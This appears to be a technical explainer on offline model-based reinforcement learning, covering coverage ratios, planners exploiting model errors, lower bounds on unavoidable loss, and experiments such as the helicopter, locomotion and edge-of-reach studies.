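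| Result of the one record of b | Probability | Predicted return of b | Planner's choice | Return the planner expects | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State paying 1 | 0.2 | 9 | b | 9 | 1.8 |
| State paying 0 | 0.8 | 0 | a | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Average | | 1.8 | | 5.4 | 3.96 |

The estimate for b is right on average, but the planner acts on it only when the estimate is high. When it is low, the planner ignores b, so the underestimate does no harm. As a result, the planner does worse on average than it would by always choosing a, and it predicts 5.4 when it will get 3.96. The expected loss is 0.54, and a million more records of a would not reduce it.

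More records of b would help. With nine of them, the chance of choosing b by mistake falls from 20% to about 2%. Adding more poorly tested actions has the opposite effect. If ten actions are like b and the log contains each of them once, the chance that at least one had a lucky result is 89%, and the expected loss rises to 2.4. The planner chooses the action with the highest estimated value, and that estimate is more likely to be wrong when there are more poorly tested actions.

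*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with noisy rewards and no dynamics. One option has an average reward of 1 and the other 0, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The data contain the good option N−1 times and the bad one once. Choosing the option with the higher observed average gives an expected loss of at least 0.075, however large N is. The good option's observed average falls below 1 half the time, and the bad option's single result exceeds 1 at least 15% of the time. The proof multiplies these two probabilities to get the bound. For large N the expected loss is about 0.16, because the good option's observed average is then almost exactly 1. Choosing whichever option appears more often in the data would always select the good option here.

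Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, turn this asymmetry into a theorem about maximising any estimate in place of the real objective. In the notation used here,

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ min_π { [J(π⋆) − J(π)] + [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] } + max_π [Ĵ(π) − J(π)]

The first term is small if there is at least one good policy that the model does not underestimate by much, so underestimates can do harm only when they affect all the good policies. The second term is small only if the model does not overestimate any policy by much. In the original two-action example, the first term is 4.5 − 9 = −4.5 and the second is 9, so the bound equals the actual loss of 4.5.

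Buckman and colleagues then argue that real problems are usually close to the worst case. Most tasks have an enormous number of bad policies and only a few good ones, and the data leave most policies' returns very uncertain. The model will probably overrate several policies, the planner will pick one of those, and that policy will probably be bad. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how large the overestimates are. If the model's errors are small compared with the gap between good and bad policies, even the most overrated bad policy will not rank first. Errors that shift all predictions by the same amount also leave the ranking unchanged.

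### Sampling every pair equally

If the planner might choose anything, the safest log covers everything. This is why Ross and Bagnell say that the best ν for their Batch procedure is often uniform. With |S| states and |A| actions, a uniform ν gives each pair a weight of 1/(|S||A|). No policy's occupancy of a pair can exceed 1, so no coverage ratio can exceed |S||A|. The bound from Theorem 3.1 becomes

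J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ [Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π̂)] + |S||A| H ε

The two-state room has three state-action pairs, since the fan has only one setting when the room is cool. Under uniform sampling, the policy that picks low when warm would have a ratio of 1.8 instead of 207. A log of 1,000 records would contain low fan in a warm room about 333 times instead of twice, and the planner would almost certainly learn that the low setting cools the room badly.

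But the guarantee weakens as the number of state-action pairs grows. With 1,000 pairs, γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, the bound is below the span of possible returns only if ε is less than about 0.00011. More data can reduce ε that far when the model is a full table of probabilities, but not always when the true dynamics lie outside the model class, because some modelling error then remains and the factor |S||A| multiplies it too.

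Uniform sampling is often best, but not always. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) define coverability as the smallest possible value of the largest ratio over all policies when someone who knows the environment designs ν. For episodes of fixed length, they prove that coverability equals the sum, over state-action pairs, of the highest probability with which any policy can reach each pair, taken at the step where this sum is largest. The same argument works for discounted occupancy, and the best ν weights each pair in proportion to its maximum occupancy under any policy. In the room, these maximums are 0.79 for the cool state, 0.41 for low fan when warm and 0.21 for high fan when warm. Coverability is their sum, 1.41, whereas the largest ratio under uniform sampling is 2.4.

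The difference can be enormous in a large environment. If the states are camera images of a machine with 20 internal conditions and 5 controls, the number of possible images is astronomical, and a uniform ν would put almost all its probability on images of static. Xie and colleagues show that coverability in such a case depends on the number of hidden conditions, not on the number of images, so here it is at most 100 (20 conditions times 5 controls). This shows that a good ν exists, but it does not help someone whose log came from a poor one.

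Sampling pairs uniformly also differs from running the system with random actions. Uniform sampling usually requires being able to put the system into any chosen state, as in a simulator, while a random policy visits only the states that random actions lead to. For example, suppose a lock has four buttons and opens after ten correct presses in a row. Random pressing opens it about once in a million attempts, so a policy that knows the code is about a million times as likely to make the tenth correct press. Xiao and colleagues show that at step t, counting from zero, no policy can be more than |A|^min(t+1, |S|) times as likely as the random policy to visit a given pair.

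The ratio is therefore finite, and they use it to prove that planning without safeguards eventually succeeds with random-policy data. The number of episodes in their guarantee grows as |A| raised to roughly the number of states or the number of steps that matter, whichever is smaller. The random policy is still the best logging policy in their worst-case analysis if the policy must be fixed without any knowledge of the environment.

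### With full coverage, careless planning is nearly optimal

When the data do contain every pair equally often, planning without safeguards performs far better than the L1 bounds suggest. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, analyse the simplest procedure: draw N next states for each pair, fit the table by counting, and solve the control problem in that table. For rewards between 0 and 1, the resulting policy is within ε of the best from every starting state, with high probability, once N is of the order of

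1 / ((1−γ)³ ε²)

up to a logarithmic factor. Here ε is the permitted loss of return, not the model error. The total is N|S||A| records. "Minimax optimal" means that no method can guarantee the same accuracy in every environment with substantially fewer records. For γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 1, which is a tenth of the maximum return, the formula gives 1,000 records per pair before the constant and the logarithm.

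The L1 argument would require many more records. Estimating the probabilities of |S| possible next states from N records gives an expected L1 error of up to about √(|S|/N). With this error in the bound for two policies, N must be about H²|S|/ε². For 1,000 states and the same γ and ε, that is 8.1 million records per state-action pair.

The planner needs fewer records mainly because the model's transition probabilities don't all have to be accurate. The exact form of the simulation lemma contains only the one-step error g(s,a), the error in the average value of the next state. This average is a single number, and N records estimate it about equally well whether there are ten possible next states or a million. The planner can therefore find a good policy from a table whose individual probabilities are mostly wrong. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their guarantee applies even when there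 are too few records to estimate the transition probabilities accurately.

The values being averaged in this argument come from planning in the fitted table, so they depend on the records that are supposed to test them. The lucky record caused the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues avoid it by building, for each state s, an auxiliary model in which s is a dead end with a fixed payoff. Values in the auxiliary model do not depend on the records from s, so ordinary statistics apply to them. With a suitable payoff, they are also almost identical to the values in the fitted table. Because the variance of the whole return is limited, the next state's value cannot be highly variable at every step of a path, which saves a further factor of 1/(1−γ).

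Later work extended the result to smaller samples. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem covers permitted losses up to 1/√(1−γ), which in effect requires at least on the order of 1/(1−γ)² records per pair. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* lowers this to the order of 1/(1−γ) for a planner that first adds small random changes to the rewards. At γ = 0.99, the minimum falls from on the order of 10,000 records per pair to on the order of 100. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) then removed the need for these changes. The theorem as Chen and colleagues now state it covers every meaningful level of accuracy, since no method can be sure of beating a random guess with fewer than about 1/(1−γ) records per pair.

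If every state-action pair is sampled equally often, adding safeguards to a fitted model can reduce the data needed in the worst case by at most constant and logarithmic factors. But this theorem assumes that a finite table can represent the true dynamics, and Xiao and colleagues find equal sampling hard to imagine outside a simulator. The cooling and power-station logs described earlier meet neither condition.

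### Finer measures than the largest ratio

The largest ratio depends on a single state-action pair, even if the policy almost never goes there. Suppose a policy spends 0.1% of its occupancy on a pair that makes up one record in a million, and the log is representative everywhere else. The largest ratio is 1,000. The average ratio along the policy's path is only about 2, because the bad pair contributes 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 and the rest contributes about 1. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality allows the average to replace the maximum:

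Σ d_π Δ ≤ √(Σ d_π²/ν) · √(Σ ν Δ²)

The first sum on the right is the average ratio, but the second factor uses the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. In this case, the limit is about 1.4 times the root-mean-square error, instead of 1,000 times the average error.

Chen and colleagues describe another repair, the clipped ratio, which caps the best policy's occupancy of a pair at 1/|S|. Under uniform sampling, the ordinary ratio can be as high as |S||A|, but the clipped ratio never exceeds |A|. With 1,000 states and four actions, these limits are 4,000 and 4. Many of their guarantees for methods that penalise uncertainty still hold with the clipped ratio. Those guarantees require a number of records proportional to |S| times the ratio, so with clipping the requirement under uniform sampling is proportional to |S||A|, as in Agarwal and colleagues' theorem. The clipped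 ratio is still infinite for a pair with no records.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a stricter condition, pushforward concentrability, which is never smaller than the ordinary largest ratio over policies and can be arbitrarily larger. A guarantee that uses pushforward concentrability therefore applies to fewer logs than one that uses the ordinary ratio. Coverability is never larger than the ordinary ratio for any ν.

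All of these measures depend only on where the data lie and don't account for what the model can infer from them. Suppose that a fan's cooling effect is exactly proportional to its speed and the log contains speeds of 20% and 40%. A speed of 60% has an infinite ratio, but a model that has learned the proportion from the logged speeds will be right about 60% too. The loss depends on how much larger the model's error can be along the policy's path than in the log, and this may be finite even where the ratio of frequencies is infinite. The benefit disappears if proportionality fails above 40%, which can't be checked from the log.

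*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) compares two measures that depend on the candidate models. The robust measure guards against every model still considered plausible, while the Bayesian measure weights models by their probability given the data. If the true dynamics are among the plausible models, the robust measure is no larger than the usual ratio of frequencies. The Bayesian measure is never larger than the robust one, and it can be finite where the robust one is infinite. The Bayesian measure therefore requires less of the data, but it relies on sensible prior probabilities and suits a planner that considers many models rather than the single fitted model studied here.

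Coverage is still hard to check. The best policy is unknown, so, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, nobody can compute its ratio exactly from data. Practitioners have to use substitutes such as estimated frequency ratios or effective sample size, which is the number of fully informative records equivalent to an uneven log.

The chosen policy is easier to inspect because it is known once planning is done. An analyst can run π̂ in the model and count the records behind each action it takes. If the model is accurate on well-logged pairs, it will also accurately predict where π̂ first leaves those pairs, although its later predictions may be wrong. In the two-action example, the analyst would see at the first step that the plan relies on an action with no records.

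## Losses that no method can avoid

When a log lacks an action, as in the two-action example, a careless planner and a cautious one each lose return in some environment. Researchers measure this loss with lower bounds, which prove that every method loses at least a certain amount in some environment.

### Two environments with the same log

The usual proof constructs two environments that produce the same data but need different policies. A method that has only the data must treat both alike, so it fails in at least one.

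Suppose a process starts at a fork with probability p, and otherwise in a state that pays 1 at every step. The fork itself pays nothing and has three actions. The log contains only the first, which leads to a state that pays 0 forever. One of the other two leads to the paying state and the other to the zero state, and the two environments differ only in which is which. Whatever probabilities a learner gives to the two unlogged actions, the right one gets at most ½ in at least one environment. The learner there loses at least half of what the best policy collects from the fork:

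J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≥ ½ p γ/(1−γ)

The best policy takes an unlogged action only at the first step, and only if it starts at the fork, so its occupancy of unlogged pairs is μ = (1−γ)p. Putting μ into the formula gives

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≥ ½ μ γ/(1−γ)²

This is ½Hμ for a reward range of 1. At γ = 0.9 it is 45μ, and at γ = 0.99 it is 4,950μ. The multiplier is large because one visit adds only 1−γ to the occupancy but can eliminate all later reward. Neither more computing power nor more data from the same logging policy would help.

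### A long route with no logged way forward

A learner at the fork can still guess right half the time. In Proposition 4, Kidambi and colleagues use a longer route on which guessing almost never works. It has k+1 states in a row, where k is 10·log(1/(1−γ)), or about 46 at γ = 0.99. Each state has three actions. Action a₁ always moves the system one state forward, except in the last state, where it keeps the system in place and earns a reward of 1 per step. There is no other reward. The process starts in state 1 with a small probability p and in the last state otherwise.

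The log contains only three kinds of record: a₁ in state 1, which leads to state 2; a₂ in state 2, which leads back to state 1; and a₁ in the last state. It has no record of a forward move from state 2 or any later state before the last. The forward actions can't be inferred from their names either, because swapping the effects of unlogged actions gives a different environment with exactly the same log. State 2 has two candidates for the forward action, and each of the next 44 states has three. That makes about 2 × 10²¹ possible arrangements at γ = 0.99, and a policy that fixes one action per state reaches the last state in only one of them.

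Randomising doesn't help much. Suppose both wrong actions lead one state back, as the logged one does. In the worst arrangement for the policy, it takes the forward action with probability at most ½ in state 2 and at most ⅓ in each later state. Its chance of getting from state 2 to the end before falling back to state 1 is then at most one in 35 trillion, so it loses nearly everything the best policy would earn from state 1.

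For rewards between −R_max and R_max, the printed result is

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≥ R_max/(4(1−γ)²) · ε/log(1/(1−γ))

Here ε is meant to be an upper bound on μ, the best policy's occupancy of unlogged pairs, and p is ε/((1−γ)·log(1/(1−γ))). The proposition covers every γ ≥ 0.95.

The printed constants are wrong. The last step of the proof requires 1/(2(1−γ)) to be at least 10·log(1/(1−γ)), which holds only when γ is at least about 0.989. The printed occupancy is also wrong. From state 1, the best policy takes k−1 unlogged actions in a row, so the occupancy μ is p(γ − γ^k), which approaches 10ε as γ approaches 1.

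| γ | 1/(2(1−γ)) | 10·log(1/(1−γ)) | Actual occupancy μ | Loss if the learner never gets through, as a multiple of the printed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 30 | 4.9ε | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 46 | 7.8ε | 2.5 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 69 | 9.5ε | 3.7 |

At γ = 0.95, even a learner that never gets through loses less than the printed minimum. At the higher values of γ, the loss exceeds the minimum, but only because ε is smaller than the occupancy. With μ in place of ε, the loss at γ = 0.99 is about a third of the minimum the formula gives. Redoing the proof with the correct occupancy gives a constant of 1/40 instead of 1/4, for γ of at least 0.989.

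The proof has another gap, which is easier to repair. It derives a small discounted reward from the very long average time to reach the end, but this doesn't follow in general. A policy that reaches the end immediately half the time and never reaches it otherwise has an infinite average time but keeps half the reward. The conclusion still holds in the proof's example because each attempt has only a tiny chance of getting through.

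Proposition 4 is therefore best read as showing that the loss no method can avoid grows in proportion to μ/(1−γ)², up to constants and a logarithmic factor. The fork gives the same scaling for every γ, without the logarithm. This scaling also matches, up to a constant, the limit (described in a later section) that Kidambi and colleagues prove for their method with unlimited data and exact planning.

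The proposition also assumes that a policy chooses actions from the current state alone. If wrong moves lead only one state back, a policy with a memory could try actions during deployment and remember which ones worked. At γ = 0.99 it would get through in about 135 steps on average, and the delay would lose much of the reward but not all of it. Memory doesn't help at the fork, because the first mistake there is permanent.

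### Data from a policy chosen in advance

In both examples so far, the logging policy never takes certain actions. A policy that tries every action avoids this problem, but the learner may still need an impractical amount of data. Xiao and colleagues ask how many episodes a learner needs if someone must fix the logging policy before knowing anything about the environment. The policy may randomise, but it can't use memory or change in response to the data.

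The hard case resembles the lock described earlier, in which only one sequence of buttons works. Each state in a chain has one action that leads forward, which is the one the logging policy chooses least often. Any other action leads to a dead end with no reward. The final correct action gives a noisy reward that averages +1 in one environment and −1 in the other, so the learner should complete the sequence only in the first. Knowing the sequence in advance doesn't tell the learner which environment it is in, because the two differ only in that final reward.

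An episode helps to tell the environments apart only if it completes the sequence. With |A| actions and T+1 correct choices to make, this has a probability of at most 1/|A|^(T+1). If the log has m episodes, the KL divergence between the two possible distributions of the data is at most 2m/|A|^(T+1). A standard result, the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, then implies that in one of the environments the learner fails with probability at least

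¼ exp(−2m/|A|^(T+1))

For a lock with four buttons and ten correct presses, |A|^(T+1) is about a million. If γ = 0.9 and the operator wants a return within 0.19 of the best with 95% confidence, any method needs more than about 840,000 episodes of random pressing. Even with that many, there is a 45% chance that none of them opens the lock, in which case the learner can only guess. A data collector allowed to adapt would need at most 30 failed attempts to find the sequence and a few more to measure the reward.

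In general, the number of episodes must be at least of the order of

|A|^min(|S|−1, T+1) · ln(1/δ)

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. T is the largest number of steps for which γ^T is still at least twice the permitted loss, so it is a measure of how far ahead rewards matter. The number of states limits the exponent because the chain can't be longer than the supply of states. With three states, for instance, the bound is of order |A|², however long the horizon. The requirement becomes unmanageable only when the number of states and the horizon are both large.

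Xiao and colleagues point out that the result doesn't rely on an unknown reward function, because uncertain transitions can take the place of the noisy reward. For episodes of fixed length, they prove a similar bound with an extra factor of one over the square of the permitted loss. If the goal is the long-run average reward, no finite number of episodes is enough in the worst case. A rewarding state counts fully toward that average even if the best policy takes an extremely long time to reach it, so the log may never include it.

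If the logging policy in the lock example presses its least likely button 5% of the time instead of 25%, the million becomes 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. Even when the logging policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the permitted loss, the exponential requirement still applies to closing half of that gap. This is less worrying in practice, because an operator with such a policy has little left to gain and can keep using it.

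These bounds describe a completely new system, unlike the cooling and power-station cases, where the logs came from controllers designed by people who knew the plant. Those logs probably contained much of what a good policy does. Xiao and colleagues object to relying on such data. They note that successes on benchmarks almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, and they consider that unrealistic.

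### When the log covers the best policy but the learner models only its value

If the log does cover the best policy, how well the learner can do depends on what it models. Uehara and Sun (2021) show in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* that if the learner models the dynamics and plans pessimistically, and the true dynamics belong to its model class, the log needs to cover only the policy that the learner is competing with. Their result requires more data as the model class becomes more complex.

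Many offline methods estimate Q⋆(s,a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, without modeling the dynamics. They commonly assume that the learner's candidate functions include the true Q⋆. Another common assumption is Bellman completeness, which means that for any candidate, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action is also in a known class of functions. Together, these assumptions let the learner use data to rule out wrong candidates.

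Researchers had asked whether the two assumptions are enough when the log covers the best policy, and Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that they are not. Their example has three stages and no discounting. The learner first chooses left or right. One choice gives an average reward of ½ and leads to a random member of a large group of states, which all lead to a final state A. The other gives ½ + Δ and leads through an equally large group to a final state B. The learner doesn't know which choice is which. At A or B, it picks one of three final actions.

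| Final state | Logged action z | Better of x and y | Worse of x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Left and right appear equally often in the log, but the final action is always z. The best policy goes to B and takes z, so its coverage ratio is at most 2. Neither x nor y is safe, because the log doesn't show which of them gives a reward of −2. The learner should therefore always finish with z. Reaching B is then worth 1 + Δ more than reaching A, where Δ comes from the first reward.

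But Q⋆ doesn't reflect this difference. It gives the return when all later actions are optimal, and someone who knew which of x and y was better could earn 1 at A as well. Every state in both large groups therefore has value 1 in all four candidate functions, and left and right differ only by Δ in Q⋆. In most simpler problems, confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ leads to a loss of only about Δ. Here the loss is 1 + Δ, because the learner can't carry out the policy that makes A valuable.

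The learner has two ways to find out which choice leads to B. It can detect the difference Δ in the first reward, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. Or it can find a state that appears in one record as the result of left or right and in another as leading to A or B. With |S| states, such a match is unlikely before about √|S| records. Liu and colleagues prove that any method needs at least on the order of

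(1/ε) · min(√|S|, 1/Δ²)

records, where ε is the permitted loss. Suppose each group has 100 million states, Δ is 0.001, and the log has 1,000 records from each stage. Their inequalities then imply an average loss of at least 0.4, when the best return is about 1.5.

This version assumes that the log consists of separate transitions. If the log contained whole episodes, the learner could check whether episodes that began with left ended at A or B. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the example with many middle stages, and in each one the logging policy takes a scrambling action half the time. A single scrambling action erases the link between the first choice and the final state, so the share of informative episodes roughly halves with each added stage.

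Uehara and Sun's result still holds in this example, but a class of models that is sure to contain the true model must include every way of dividing 200 million states into two equal groups. Data requirements for a finite class typically grow with the logarithm of its size, and here that logarithm is about 139 million. The list of value functions has only four members because it leaves out information that the learner needs. Extra structure can make Q⋆ sufficient. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier proof for linear value functions and give their own guarantees for problems in which the best action is better than the others by a clear margin.

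### Separating careless planning from missing information

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the sub-optimality of an offline learner into three terms. They do this for episodes of fixed length. For planning in a learned model with discounting, the same calculation gives

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = γ/(1−γ) · Σ d_π⋆ g − γ/(1−γ) · Σ d_π̂ g + (optimisation error)

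where g is the one-step error from the simulation lemma, computed with the planned policy's values in the model. The first term depends on the model's errors along the best policy's path, and Jin and colleagues call it intrinsic uncertainty. The second depends on errors along the chosen policy's path. They call it spurious correlation, because it arises when a poorly recorded action looks good by chance. The optimisation error is zero or negative if the planner always takes the best action according to the model.

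Jin and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty for uncertainty removes the spurious correlation. They also prove that no method can remove the intrinsic uncertainty for a class of environments with linear structure. In the two-state room, the intrinsic uncertainty was zero because the model had no errors along the best policy's path, so the whole loss of 1.62 came from trusting two lucky records.

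This accounting uses the true environment, which a learner doesn't know. We have to compare worst cases over the environments that remain plausible to find the loss that every method must risk. Suppose the chance that the room cools on low fan is either 0.3 or 1.0, and both values are plausible.

| Fan setting when warm | Loss if the chance is 0.3 | Loss if the chance is 1.0 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
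| Always low (planning without safeguards) | 1.62 | 0 | 1.62 |
| Always high | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Low with probability 0.41 at each step | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

No policy that depends only on the current state can have a worst-case loss below 0.42. Planning without safeguards has a worst-case loss of 1.62. About 0.42 of this is therefore due to missing information, and better planning could remove the other 1.2. Always choosing high, the well-recorded setting, removes 0.86 of that 1.2.

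How much of the loss is avoidable depends on the log. Most of the possible loss is avoidable if the log covers the best policy well and the alternatives badly, but safeguards can achieve much less if it comes from random actions in an unknown environment. For that second case, Xiao and colleagues prove similar guarantees for planning with and without a penalty for uncertainty, and both guarantees nearly match their exponential lower bound.

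## What experiments show about planning without safeguards

In experiments on simulated machines, the experimenter can run each new policy and measure its real return. We can therefore learn how often real planners exploit a model's errors and whether those errors cause the observed failures, neither of which can be determined from worst-case bounds.

### Learning to fly a simulated helicopter

Ross and Bagnell tested their Batch procedure on a simulated helicopter with 21 state dimensions and 4 control dimensions. One task was to hover while random forces and torques disturbed the aircraft. The other was a "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis four times at a fixed speed and distance, with its nose pointing at the axis.

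The experiments used three choices of the logging distribution ν. The first took the states and actions along the desired flight path and added a little random noise to each. The second came from an expert controller designed using the simulator's true dynamics. The third came from the same expert with noise added to its controls.

The learner fitted one linear model for hovering and a separate linear model for each time step of the funnel. Planning in a linear model with quadratic costs has an exact solution, so poor optimisation is unlikely to explain bad results. But no linear model describes a helicopter exactly, so this is the agnostic case. A second version of the hovering task added the one-step control delay mentioned earlier.

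Every method received 5,000 transitions for hovering without delay, 10,000 for hovering with delay and 50,000 for the funnel. Ross and Bagnell averaged the results over 20 repetitions. Batch did well with only one of the three data sources in each version of the hovering task, and in the funnel it did not do well with at least one of them. An iterative method that collected new data as it went did well with every source in every task, given enough rounds.

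The amount of data was the same, so the difference must come from which states and actions the data covered. An engineer with a fixed log usually has data from only one source and can't try others.

In the hovering tasks, the iterative method eventually did better than the expert. The expert's controller used a linear approximation that was accurate only close to a perfect hover, and the disturbances kept pushing the helicopter out of that range. The iterative method fitted its linear model to the states the helicopter reached.

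### Why new data remove the coverage ratio

The iterative method adapts DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm for learning to imitate an expert. It works as follows.

1. Start with a guess at the model, P̂₁, and plan in it to get a policy π₁.
2. In round n, toss a coin for each new record. On heads, draw a state-action pair from ν and observe the next state. On tails, run the current policy πₙ in the real environment, stop with probability 1−γ at each step, and keep only the last transition.
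3. Add the new records to all the earlier ones, fit a new model to the whole collection and plan in it to get the next policy.
4. After N rounds, return the best policy found. Another option is to pick one of the N policies at random at the start of each run.

The stopping rule in step 2 makes the retained transition a random draw from πₙ's occupancy distribution. Each round's data therefore come from the mixture

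ρₙ = ½ ν + ½ d_πₙ

To see what this does to the bound, take the earlier comparison of two policies and apply it to round n. Let Δₙ be the L1 error of the model P̂ₙ. The loss J(π′) − J(πₙ) is at most the planning error plus

½ H Σ (d_πₙ + d_π′) Δₙ

In the analysis of Batch, both occupancies have to be replaced by multiples of ν, and each replacement introduces a coverage ratio. Here d_πₙ is already part of the distribution that supplies the data, so only d_π′ needs replacing, and it is at most c(π′)ν. A coverage ratio is never below 1, because both distributions sum to one. Hence

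d_πₙ + d_π′ ≤ c(π′) (d_πₙ + ν) = 2 c(π′) ρₙ

and the loss is at most the planning error plus c(π′) H εₙ, where εₙ is the model's average error under ρₙ. The ratio c(π̂) has gone. In the earlier numerical example, with H = 90, an average error of 0.01, c(π′) = 1 and c(π̂) = 20, the Batch bound was 9.45. With the same average error under the mixture, the new bound is 0.9.

However, εₙ measures the model's error on data collected after it was fitted, because P̂ₙ determines πₙ and πₙ determines half the new data. A good fit to the old records therefore doesn't guarantee a small εₙ. Ross and Bagnell solve this by requiring a "no-regret" fitting procedure. The regret is the average error of the successive models, each tested on the next round's data, minus the average error of the single best model chosen in hindsight. With a no-regret procedure, the regret shrinks to zero, typically in proportion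 to 1/√N. Refitting to all the data so far, with some regularisation, has this property for many common model classes.

Averaging over the rounds gives their Theorem 4.1:

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ ε_plan + c(π′) H (ε_mdl + ε_rgt)

Here ε_plan is the average planning error, ε_rgt is the average regret, and ε_mdl is the error of the best model in the class on the combined data from all rounds. If no model in the class fits the combined data, ε_mdl stays large and the theorem doesn't guarantee a good policy. But the designer will then see a high training error and know that the class is inadequate, whereas Batch can have a low training error and still produce a bad policy.

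The even split between ν and the current policy also matters, because if the share from ν became very small, a limited model class might fit the learned policies' data at the expense of the records of what good policies do. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng used the expert's data only in the first round. In the helicopter tests, it improved on its initial policy and then levelled off.

The two-state room is an example of this correction. The first plan runs the fan on low when the room is warm, because the model's estimate comes from two records that both happened to show the room cooling. Suppose the next round adds 100 records. About 50 come from running this policy, and about 20 of those record low fan in a warm room. Roughly six of the 20 will show the room cooling, so the estimated chance of cooling falls from 1 to about 0.36. The planner chooses high whenever that estimate is below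 0.63, so after one round it switches to high, which is the better setting.

With a fixed batch, step 2 is impossible because nobody can run πₙ in the real environment. Running it in the learned model would only reproduce the model's errors. Reweighting the logged records to match πₙ's behaviour doesn't work in general either, because the weights would have to be d_πₙ/ν, which reintroduces the coverage ratio, and state-action pairs with no records can't be reweighted.

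### Four locomotion tasks with and without safeguards

In 2020, Kidambi and colleagues compared planning with and without safeguards on four simulated locomotion tasks: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant. For each task, a partly trained policy produced a log equivalent to a million time steps. Both versions fitted neural networks to the log, then improved a policy inside the learned model by natural policy gradient, which changes the policy in small steps. The version with safeguards, MOReL, also penalised policies for entering regions that the log covers poorly.

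The unprotected version did better than the theory might suggest, often matching BCQ and BEAR, two model-free methods of the time. Those methods learn from the log without modelling its dynamics, and they limit how far the new policy can depart from logged behaviour. The table gives the returns of the logging policies and the three protected methods; Kidambi and colleagues present the unprotected results as learning curves.

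| Task | Logging policy (approximate) | BCQ | BEAR | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,543 | 0 | 3,642 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,000 | 5,064 | 5,325 | 6,028 |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 2,095 | 2,646 | 3,709 |
| Ant | 1,000 | 1,921 | 2,100 | 3,663 |

Matching BCQ or BEAR therefore usually meant a large improvement on the policy that produced the log. But on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the unprotected policy's real return could drop quickly after a few hundred steps of optimisation, while with the penalty it rose almost steadily. Kidambi and colleagues conclude that the unprotected planner was over-exploiting the model. They also note that badly coordinated actions can make these three simulated robots fall over.

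The timing fits the theory, because small changes to a policy make small changes to the states it visits, so a brief optimisation limits how far the planner can move towards the model's errors. Stopping early is thus a safeguard, although nobody designed it as one here. It is hard to use offline because an operator with only a log can't see when the real return peaks, and the return predicted by the model may keep rising while the real return falls. The experimenters could see the peak because they measured each policy's return in the real environment. The best point on an unprotected learning curve is therefore a poor guide to the return an operator would get.

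### Failures with a perfect model

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation other than model error for many failures. When they replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else, performance often collapsed. It should have improved if model error were the only problem.

Their tests used D4RL, a standard collection of logs on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The existing method they tested, MOBILE, penalises disagreement among several learned models. With the true dynamics there is no disagreement, so the penalty is zero and MOBILE becomes identical to similar methods without their penalties. The last column shows RAVL, the alternative that Sims and colleagues propose.

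| Task and log | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
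| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The cause lies in how these methods plan. They start simulated runs from logged states and stop them after a few steps, typically one or five in these tests, so that prediction errors can't accumulate. A learned value function Q then estimates everything that would have happened afterwards. Training repeatedly applies the update

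Q(s,a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

to the simulated transitions. Suppose that every run lasts five steps and that some state is exactly five steps from the nearest logged state. Runs can end in that state, but they never continue from it. Its value therefore appears on the right of the update and never on the left, so training uses the value without ever correcting it. Sims and colleagues call such a state "edge-of-reach".

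An error in that value spreads backwards and is multiplied by γ at each step. At γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 at the end of a five-step run adds 95 to the estimate at its start. The policy then learns to head for the states with the most overestimated values, so training uses those values more often.

Sims and colleagues tested this explanation in a simple environment where a point moves around a plane. Full episodes last 30 steps, but they limited simulated runs to 10 steps. Although the dynamics were exact, the estimated values grew without limit, and the final policy ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When the team supplied correct values only at the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states over training, the policy learned the task. Nothing else changed, so this is strong evidence for the mechanism.

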